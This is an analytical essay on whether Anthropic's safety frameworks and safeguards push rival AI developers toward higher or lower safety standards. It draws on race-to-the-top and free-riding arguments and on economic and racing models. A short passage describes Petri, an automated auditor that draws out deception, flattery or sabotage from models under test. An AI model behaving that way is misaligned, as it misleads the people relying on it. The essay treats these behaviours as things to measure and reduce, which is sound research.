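# Does one AI developer's safety investment raise or lower its competitors' standards?

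## What safety frameworks are, and what would count as influence on rivals

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with each other and with Meta and xAI for many of the same customers. Within legal requirements, each company decides how much to spend on keeping its models from causing serious harm.

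A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP made the company's further work on AI conditional on safety measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The paper is by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on such policies.

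Anthropic wrote the RSP partly to influence its competitors. In a post introducing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that other companies would adopt similar policies, and called this a "race to the top", in which one developer's better safety practice leads its competitors to improve theirs. But a competitor might instead benefit from Anthropic's safety work and do less of its own, which economists call free-riding. It is hard to tell which happened, partly because outsiders can't see much of a company's safety work.

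### What a company can invest in, and what outsiders can see

Published policies are the easiest form of safety investment to observe, because anyone can read a framework, compare it with another company's and notice when the wording changes. Anthropic (2026) keeps eight versions of the RSP online, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, and offers copies of four with the changes marked.

Safeguards on the models themselves are partly visible because users run into them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes with harmless questions. Outsiders, including competitors, can also test a safeguard by trying to break through it, but they cannot see what it costs the developer. Anthropic's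 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the extra computing for an earlier set of safeguards as "moderate" and gave no figure.

Security is much harder to judge from outside. Its main purpose is to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's protections. In 2025 Anthropic reported using more than 100 security controls. It has described its plans only in outline, because publishing exactly how the controls work would help attackers, so readers have to take most of its account on trust.

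Outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to report about its testing. Developers publish a "system card" with a new model, describing their tests and results. Some outside bodies are more closely involved. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of risk. Companies do other testing themselves. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated system to attack its own biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic itself judged that the system had met its goal, which was to find at least as much as all the outsiders the company pays to look for such weaknesses.

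Safety research includes work on how to train models carefully and how to examine what is happening inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), counts both among the factors that determine whether people lose control of a model. Published research is an unusual safety investment because competitors can use it without paying for it. For example, Anthropic's researchers described the method behind the company's main biological-weapons safeguard in a paper that any rival could read. Outsiders can find little evidence of research that a company keeps internal.

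Safety staff and budgets may be the hardest to observe. METR found nine elements that recur across the frameworks, and neither safety staffing nor safety spending is among them. The frameworks contain promises, and outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep those promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that little information is public and that no standard external audit exists. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, but it removes some passages from the public version for reasons of law, commercial secrecy, public safety or privacy.

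### How a framework works: the case of biological weapons

Most frameworks centre on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. METR found two kinds of safeguard, one protecting the model's weights from theft and the other limiting what users can get out of the model. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting a model's release, and separate conditions for halting its development. Two further elements are how often to test a model and how to draw out everything it can do, so that the results do not understate the danger. The last two are accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside reviewer, and a procedure for revising the policy.

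An if-then commitment joins these parts in a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic worked through one in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and had to decide whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic first tested Opus 4 with substitutes for the real experiment, which no company can run. These included tasks about acquiring viruses and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these than Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous leading model. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

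Anthropic then had to compare these results with its threshold, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threshold was described in words and did not specify a score, and Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 met it. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer use such results to argue that the risk was low, but they still did not show that it was high.

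Anthropic explained that the RSP required stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Another framework could define the threshold in the same words but require safeguards only once the company has confirmed that a model crossed it. The two frameworks could then lead to different decisions about the same model.

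These safeguards were ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company had never used before. Half of ASL-3 dealt with misuse. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were aimed mainly at "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that repeatedly get past a model's defences, because Anthropic had concluded from talks with biosecurity experts that a would-be attacker would need help over many exchanges. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower, more thorough monitoring, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers when a new jailbreak appeared. Vetted organisations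 with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

The other half of ASL-3 was security against thieves other than states. For instance, two people had to approve access to the model's weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights make a very large file, a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. Eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic changed a footnote in the RSP. According to its list of revisions, the security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it shows that a developer making an if-then commitment sets both the condition and the required response, and can change either.

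Finally, Anthropic decided to release Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, after determining that the model did not need the stricter level above. It kept the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold. The RSP of that time also included a pause commitment, under which Anthropic would stop developing or deploying a model until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

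Anthropic still goes through much the same steps, under new names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the lower threshold "CB-1", which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches "CB-2" if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgment about a later model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

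Developers can now release the same model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Everyone can use the version with strong safeguards, while organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity must apply for the other. A developer can also hold a model back altogether. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A delayed release is perhaps the step that competitors notice soonest, because it gives them a chance to win customers.

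### What a rival can do, and how to tell whether the leader caused it

Suppose a leading developer adds classifiers to its models to block help with biological weapons, and publishes the policy that led it to do so. A rival can match the leader in substance by building protection that works about as well, whatever it calls it. It can match the leader only on paper, by publishing a similar threshold and a similar promise when the safeguard behind them is weak or the promise leaves the company too much discretion to be binding. It can ignore the leader and carry on as planned. Or it can do less than it had planned, perhaps because the leader's published research has made some of its own work unnecessary, or because customers who dislike the leader's restrictions want a model without them.

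A rival may respond differently in different areas, for example by copying the leader's classifiers but leaving its own security unchanged. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a rival ignored the leader or cut back in response, since either could leave it with weak safeguards. To distinguish the two, they would need to know what the rival would otherwise have done, which it may never have written down.

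A leader's influence on a rival has to be measured as the difference between the standards the rival adopted and those it would have adopted without the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 before the leader acts and 6 out of 10 two years later. If they would have stayed at 3, the leader raised them by three points. If the rival would have reached 6 anyway, the leader had no effect. If a government would have forced the rival up to 8, but held off because the leader's example made voluntary promises look sufficient, the leader lowered the rival's standards by two points, even though they doubled over the period. Standards can therefore rise across an industry even if rivals are free-riding on the leader.

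If a rival adopts a safety measure after the leader does, that is weak evidence that the leader influenced it. The rival may have been drafting its own policy already. A government may have asked every company for the same thing, or the companies may have had the same advisers. METR, for instance, publishes sample frameworks and offers help to any frontier developer that wants to write one. Progress in the technology can also lead companies to adopt similar measures independently. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models within a few months in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Two of the three may have been following the other, but the same sequence would have occurred if the companies had ignored each other and their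 models had become dangerous at about the same time.

"Without the leader" could mean that Anthropic kept its policy private, that it published the policy but never built the safeguards, or that the company never existed. In the last case, its staff and customers would have gone elsewhere, and the other developers would have had one fewer competitor. The narrowest version, in which Anthropic does not publish in September 2023, is the easiest to reason about. Even then, another company might have published something similar a few months later. Anthropic's influence would then be limited to the effects of publishing those months earlier and of whatever was particular to its wording.

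Anthropic has its own account of its influence, but it also has a stake in the answer. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making safety a universal practice, backed by law, among the five goals against which the company measures itself. Anthropic's staff know things about the period that outsiders do not, so their account is worth considering, but a company that set out to lead is inclined to conclude that others followed.

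There are three competing explanations. The leader may raise its rivals' standards by showing that a safeguard is affordable and embarrassing developers that lack it. Rivals may free-ride, sharing the benefits of safety while the leader pays for it. Or governments and shared advisers may drive the standards of every developer, including the leader, in which case it mattered little that the leader went first.

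Some evidence distinguishes these explanations better than the order of events does. A draft that a rival wrote before the leader's announcement would count against imitation. An unusual phrase or arbitrary number repeated in the rival's framework would support imitation, at least of the document. An expensive safeguard that no law required is more informative than a document, since promises are easy to make. And if the leader's example was keeping rivals' standards high, those standards should fall when the leader loosens its own policy, unless the law requires them by then.

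## The view that a safety leader pulls its rivals up

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it explained how it had expected the original policy to work. The RSP would make safeguards a condition of training and launching new models, so that staff would build the safeguards sooner. It would also put pressure on other companies to publish similar policies, which might in time become industry standards or shape the law. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade competitors and governments that everyone needed the same safeguards. Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could build alone, such as defences against misuse by states.

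Anthropic's own assessment of this plan was mixed. It credited the RSP with pushing it to build better safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But the thresholds had created little agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly. In some cases Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. On this account, Anthropic's evidence did little to convince its competitors, and if they changed because of Anthropic, it was mostly because its example changed their incentives.

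Two months before the RSP, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, used the phrase "race to the top" when he told a US Senate subcommittee he hoped that the safety measures in Claude 2 would inspire the rest of the industry to do better. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that he later explained his thinking to TIME magazine by comparing the AI industry to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. He said the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly, and he wanted to change the incentives until the dilemma went away. A good example is not enough to do that, because rivals must also profit from safety or lose by neglecting it. Amodei and his co-founders have suggested several ways this could happen.

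### Proof that a safeguard is affordable

A company may hold back from a safeguard because it expects to lose customers or fall behind. That worry is harder to defend if a competitor uses the same safeguard in a commercial product and keeps growing. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, one of them compared it to a carmaker that builds seat belts and lets everyone else copy them. The company's best example is its ASL-3 safeguards, which it reported introducing on its own and at "reasonable costs" to itself.

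If rivals were waiting for this kind of proof, they would adopt a safeguard some time after Anthropic had used it, and the companies most worried about cost would adopt it once they saw the results. The first safety frameworks cannot have spread this way, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs long before Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and had no results to look at.

A leader can also discourage its rivals from being cautious by showing that caution is expensive, as Anthropic probably did with the first Claude. It finished training the model in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Perrigo judged that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had delayed the release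 by roughly six months, with real commercial consequences.

A leader also cannot demonstrate a safeguard it is unable to build. Anthropic warned that stricter levels might be beyond any single company, and cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND judged that nobody could yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights if they made it a top priority, and that stopping them would probably require help from national security agencies.

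### A policy to copy

Writing a safety framework takes time, much of it from senior people. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, he said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's RSP for three months and had written several drafts from scratch, while one of his co-founders had given it half their time. Drawing on this experience, he advised other companies to involve their top executives, build the policy into product plans so that a missed safety deadline delays a launch, and make someone accountable for following it. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for compliance reported to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

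A published policy spares competitors some of this work. If they used it, their frameworks should resemble Anthropic's in structure and wording, and should have taken less time to write.

Later frameworks with the same structure as Anthropic's may, however, owe as much to Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to one co-founder in Anthropic's published conversation, the idea came out of the founders' discussions with him in late 2022. They first considered stopping at a fixed point until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then settled on a series of thresholds with stricter measures at each. They also decided that an outside body should present the idea, because they thought companies would be less likely to adopt a policy that came from a competitor. Christiano worked out a design, and Anthropic published its own version within a month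 or two of his announcement.

A template may matter most to people inside a rival company who already want a similar policy. In his fullest account of the race to the top, a 2024 interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that individuals at other companies had responded to the RSP by pushing harder for something similar. Employees can more easily ask their chief executive for a policy when a competitor has just published one. This could explain why frameworks appeared so quickly, but only those individuals could confirm it.

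### Customers who want reliable models

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, then its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting a race to the top among the company's values, and adds that "the market agrees". One co-founder said that customers do not want models that make things up or are easy to jailbreak, and that some had told Anthropic they chose Claude because it was safer. In Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large businesses. But Amodei has since admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

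Anthropic's sales are weak evidence either way, because customers also choose a model for how well it writes code. A rival losing customers over a particular fault and then fixing it would be stronger evidence.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argued that market pressure to release new models also gives companies a strong reason to improve alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. This argument does not depend on a safety leader. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released for anyone to use. One AI model puts the model under test through long, realistic conversations and tries to draw out behaviour such as deception, flattery or sabotage. Another model then scores the conversation. Jan Leike, who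 leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave developers their first measure of alignment that they could steadily improve. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart saw significant progress at Google and OpenAI as well as at Anthropic.

Rinehart also drew on Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who argued that nobody can know in advance what will make people safe, so society has to find out by trying things and correcting its mistakes. Wildavsky thought each correction makes the next one easier.

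The Petri scores only partly support this argument. Rinehart himself called xAI "a different story altogether", even though it competes in the same market. Anthropic also released Petri for free, so its rivals may have improved because they had a better auditing tool, regardless of what their customers wanted. Rinehart also warned that the trend might not last through the next tenfold increase in capability.

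The larger difficulty is that some risks do not visibly affect customers. A business will probably notice if its coding assistant lies about its work, and can switch to another developer. But it sees no benefit from a filter against biological weapons, and notices the filter only when it blocks a harmless question. Weak security around a model's weights does not affect the business unless someone steals them, and the victims may then be people who were never the developer's customers. Wildavsky's method has a related weakness, because people can learn from a mistake only if they can still correct it.

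Amodei does not seem to expect the market to cover such cases. He told Perrigo that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, but that its legal structure lets it act differently when a decision affects outsiders who never consented to the transaction. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the market would deliver the benefits of AI, but that the risks might or might not get the attention they needed.

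If customers were the main influence on safety, rivals would improve fastest at what buyers notice, such as reliability, and slowest at weapons filters and security. Equal progress on both would suggest that something besides customers was influencing safety.

### Staff and reputation

Amodei's main example of the race to the top is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic formed a team early on under co-founder Chris Olah and published its results, even though the work had no commercial use for years. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei sees such research as a public good. The research also attracted recruits. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would ask new staff to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. Anthropic lost its hiring advantage and had to find something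 new to offer, which he considered a good result.

Researchers can tell a serious safety programme from a superficial one better than most customers can, so they may put more pressure on rivals to do substantive work. The best evidence of this would be a company that started an interpretability team, or gave an existing one more computing power, after losing candidates to Anthropic. The mere existence of these teams is weaker evidence, because interpretability became more promising over the same years and a company could want it for its own reasons.

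Hiring can also take away the people who would have argued for safety at a rival. Anthropic began this way when Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more of its staff soon joined them. Amodei defends leaving on the grounds that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that a company changes its rivals more by succeeding with a better vision. But one of his co-founders warned that if Anthropic sacrificed its business for the sake of purity, it would leave the decisions to people who do not care about safety. An AI company has the same problem when its most safety-minded staff leave for Anthropic.

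Companies also care how they compare with their rivals in public. Amodei said that nobody wants to look like the irresponsible one, and that some companies took up interpretability for this reason. A developer that fears embarrassment has good reason to respond quickly and visibly. It might publish a framework within months but leave its security unchanged.

The leader can be embarrassed too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic had used under the RSP to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. Anthropic had published a standard that its competitors could judge it by. Good ideas can also pass from a competitor to the leader. In 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and Amodei counted it as another success for the race to the top. He thought it had much in common with constitutional AI, Anthropic's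 earlier method of training a model on written principles, but he also said it contained some things that Anthropic's method lacked and could adopt. When two companies learn from each other like this, one cannot tell from their similar practices which of them led.

### From company practice to law

At the UK summit, Amodei described policies like the RSP as a prototype for regulation but not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of each company's policy into tests and audits backed by oversight. Legislators can require a practice with more confidence if a company already follows it. One of Anthropic's co-founders recalled explaining the RSP to senators, who found it so ordinary that they were surprised some companies had no such policy.

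Anthropic credits the principles behind the RSP and similar policies with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI. By its account, all three require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. If company practice was the source, the definitions and duties in these rules should follow those in the companies' frameworks, and the rules' drafters should be able to confirm it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass both state laws and another in Illinois. This lobbying makes the influence of company practice harder to judge, because a company can help to pass a law by campaigning for it even if its own example persuaded no one.

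Rivals that copy a policy may still oppose a law built on the same idea. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that SB 1047, a California bill debated in 2024, had much of the structure of an RSP. Google and OpenAI already had frameworks by then, but they firmly opposed the bill, as did Meta and Microsoft. Their opposition is understandable, since a company can rewrite its own framework but has to obey a law. It also suggests that adopting a framework committed Google and OpenAI to less than it appeared to.

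By June 2026 Amodei saw competitors coming to accept positions that Anthropic had held for years. He was already going further, asking for qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for governments to have the power to block a model that failed.

### Adler's objection: pressure does not reach everyone

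Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make AI safer. When a model becomes untrustworthy, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it. Once one company has found a fix, its rivals need one too. But in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025) argued that pressure to be safer does not ensure that everyone acts safely. It leaves the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Meta, for instance, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Adler proposes to "lift up the floor" by setting minimum safety practices.

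Amodei had made much the same point a few months earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that for some dangers, it does not matter if three out of five companies are safe when the other two are not.

A safety leader can greatly reduce the danger even if only some of its rivals follow, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and a 1% chance if it is careful, independently of the others. If all five are careless, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the leader's example makes three of them careful, the chance falls to 1 − (0.99³ × 0.9²), or about 21%. If all five are careful, it is about 5%. Winning over three companies therefore roughly halves the danger, but nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the other two.

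The remaining danger could come from actors other than companies, such as thieves, who have no customers or reputation to lose. In his Senate testimony, Amodei warned that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model from a developer or adapt one that anyone can download.

Adler acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had not called a race to the top sufficient. Regulation can work together with a leader's example. The leader finds out which safeguards are practical, and a law then imposes them on companies that feel no pressure from customers or critics. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI, told Perrigo that voluntary policies were "not a bad thing" but could easily give way to the profit motive. He said governments should build regulation around them so that companies no longer set their own thresholds.

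This answer depends on laws being passed in time. In late 2024 Amodei said he would start to worry if nothing had happened by the end of 2025. California and New York did act, but the laws Anthropic supported there were about transparency, so a developer can disclose weak safeguards and still comply. In June 2026 Amodei judged that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Until the law sets a minimum standard, careful developers take on burdens that others can avoid, and Amodei has complained that this is unfair to the companies that have put the most effort into their policies.

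## The view that rivals free-ride, and a model of when they would

If a rival can use Anthropic's research, benefit from the trust Anthropic earns and pick up customers when safety work delays Anthropic, it has less reason to spend money on safety itself. Anthropic's spending could then lower standards at other companies, even if nobody there is hostile to safety.

Research is the clearest example, since competitors can use a published technique for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the "appropriability problem" and thinks it gives companies a reason to keep their advances secret. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that a company entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and will know more about customers and regulation. A rival that waits on safety can likewise see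 which of Anthropic's safeguards people break, and which ones annoy customers, before paying for its own.

One of Anthropic's co-founders used the seat belt as a comparison, but its history is mixed. Volvo let its competitors copy the three-point belt in 1959. Ford had tried to sell safety three years earlier without gaining on its competitors, but Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world. However, Arbel notes that American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo's move, and that decades passed before using three-point belts became the norm. Volvo profited because it stood out from other carmakers. That gives a company a good reason to lead, but the history also suggests that a free and proven safeguard can spread slowly.

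Investing in safety takes the leader time as well as money. Anthropic, for example, held back the first Claude. Customers who leave during such a delay go to a company that did not wait.

Companies can also benefit from a good reputation they did nothing to earn. Few voters or legislators follow the differences between one developer's safety work and another's, so if Anthropic persuades them that AI companies take the risks seriously, its rivals share the credit. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that firms can enjoy many of the benefits an association wins for its industry without joining. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers too, as Lenox (2004) noted in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. A careless developer therefore suffers only part of the harm its carelessness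 causes the industry.

### What companies have cited in practice

If voluntary safety work shields an industry from regulation, we would expect companies to cite it when someone proposes a law. There are a few documented cases, all from lobbying. In August 2024 a coalition of business groups opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Google and OpenAI also fought. Writing for the coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said many of its members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and used this to argue for a national approach instead. A month later CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, published a similar letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. The signatories said they would support an executive order or another bill the next year, perhaps based on new federal safety standards.

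OpenAI's head of global affairs also wrote to Newsom in August 2025 about whether a company that follows safety frameworks from other authorities should count as complying with California's rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

These cases only weakly support the free-riding view. The trade groups cited commitments that the White House had arranged, and Lehane was writing about international and federal frameworks. There seems to be no public record of a rival citing Anthropic's own policy as a reason to do less or to resist a law. Companies are unlikely to state such reasoning publicly, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence against free-riding, but without one the claim rests mostly on theory.

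Anthropic itself may have come closest. In its letter on SB 1047, it used its experience as the safety leader to argue for a weaker rule. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and mentioned that applying the RSP to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. After the bill was amended, Anthropic gave it cautious support.

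Voluntary promises can also help supporters of regulation. Supporters of SB 1047 said in a statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the bill asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing". A company that has publicly promised to test its models will find it harder to call a testing requirement unreasonable.

### Ellen's argument that Anthropic made racing respectable

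Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic within the AI safety community, instead accuses Anthropic's founders of making it respectable to build ever more capable models. He argues that this led people who might have opposed the race to work on it or fund it.

His account begins at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several future founders of Anthropic also published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks competitors learned from this work how to go faster. Amodei's group believed that someone else would soon have done the same, and that getting ahead would give them time to make the models safe. Ellen disputes both points. He draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao to argue that no other company was ready to spend so much on language models. Google's leaders, for instance, rejected a plan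 to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them.

Ellen then notes that Anthropic itself added another competitor to the race. Many of its early supporters expected its models to stay behind the most capable ones, but in April 2023 a leaked investor presentation described plans for a model ten times as capable as any then available. He also objects to the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because it implies that a company can keep scaling responsibly. He thinks the policy offered governments and worried researchers a minimal form of self-regulation they could accept, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions.

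If Ellen is right, a leader can do harm even when its rivals fully copy its policy, because each copy makes the race look better managed. This makes his argument hard to test, since the spread of frameworks would support it as much as it would support Anthropic's. Better evidence would come from individual cases, such as an engineer who took a job at a frontier developer because Anthropic had made the work seem responsible, or an official who dropped a plan for regulation for the same reason.

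Much of what Ellen describes happened at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and ChatGPT set off the race ten months before the RSP came out. He says his case is deliberately one-sided, and he concedes that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models. His point about adding a competitor is stronger, because it holds no matter how good the new company's policy is.

### A model of the rival's choice

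Whether a rival does more or less when the leader does more depends on what the rival gains from its own effort. Suppose the rival chooses an amount of safety effort, s, to maximise

bs + mLs − cs²/2

Here L is the leader's effort, and b is what the rival gains from each unit of its own effort whatever the leader does, for example by avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers. The cost, cs²/2, rises faster than the effort does, because a company makes the cheap improvements first. The number m is how much each unit of the leader's effort adds to, or takes away from, the value of a unit of the rival's.

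An extra unit of effort brings the rival b + mL and costs it cs. The rival keeps going until the two are equal, so its best reply is

s = (b + mL)/c

If b = 2, c = 1 and the leader doubles its effort from 2 to 4, the rival's effort rises from 2.5 to 3 when m is 0.25 and falls from 1.5 to 1 when m is −0.25. Economists call the two companies' efforts strategic complements when m is positive and strategic substitutes when it is negative. Anthropic's hope of a race to the top amounts to a belief that m is positive.

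A better leader can raise m by making a weak rival look worse to customers, recruits and journalists. Courts can also raise it, since they may treat the leader's practice as the standard of reasonable care. But m falls if the leader's research replaces work the rival would have done, if the leader's good reputation keeps regulators away from the whole industry, or if the leader's restrictions drive customers to companies with fewer. These effects can occur together, and m is their net result. It may be positive for protection against jailbreaks, which anyone can demonstrate, and negative for basic research.

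For each unit of effort the leader adds, the rival's effort changes by m/c, so a higher cost c weakens the rival's response whether m is positive or negative. With c at 4, the rival's rise from 2.5 to 3 becomes a rise from about 0.63 to 0.75. A rival that barely reacts to the leader's most expensive safeguards may therefore be free-riding or following as far as it can afford.

A leader can also lower the rival's cost, c, by giving away tools, as Anthropic did with its automated auditor, Petri. Suppose m is −0.25 and the leader's extra effort produces a free tool that cuts c from 1 to 0.6. The rival's effort then rises from 1.5 to about 1.7. Without the tool, it would have fallen to 1.

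A rival can also reduce its own safety effort and still end up better protected. If each unit of the leader's effort gives the rival half a unit of protection through published research, the free-riding rival starts with 2.5 units of protection, 1.5 from its own effort and 1 from the leader's. After the leader doubles its effort, the rival has 3 units, 1 of its own and 2 from the leader, so it spends less and its models are safer. In this example, free-riding on research costs the leader money but raises the rival's standards.

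A rival that cuts its safety effort because Anthropic has reassured regulators gets no new technique to use in its own models, so its protection falls by as much as its effort does. Free-riding is therefore more worrying when the leader provides reassurance than when it provides methods that work.

The calculation changes again if outsiders can judge only part of what the rival does. Suppose the rival divides its work into visible effort, such as a published framework, and hidden effort, such as internal security. If b and c are 1 for both kinds, and m is 0.25 for visible effort and 0 for hidden effort, the leader's move from 2 to 4 raises the rival's visible effort from 1.5 to 2 and leaves its hidden effort at 1. If the same engineers do both kinds of work, hidden effort may even fall as the company moves them to visible work.

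OpenAI may be an example. It publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel reports that the team ended up with only 1–2%. Outsiders could read the promise immediately, but the allocation was internal.

Nobody has measured m for any AI company. The model also treats the leader's effort as fixed, although a leader that expects its rivals to free-ride might do less itself.

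### When the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher situation, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that takes no precautions therefore gets its highest possible score, but is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

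Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams. More teams and more enmity make everyone less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins.

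They also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety depends on how far ahead it is. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
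| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |
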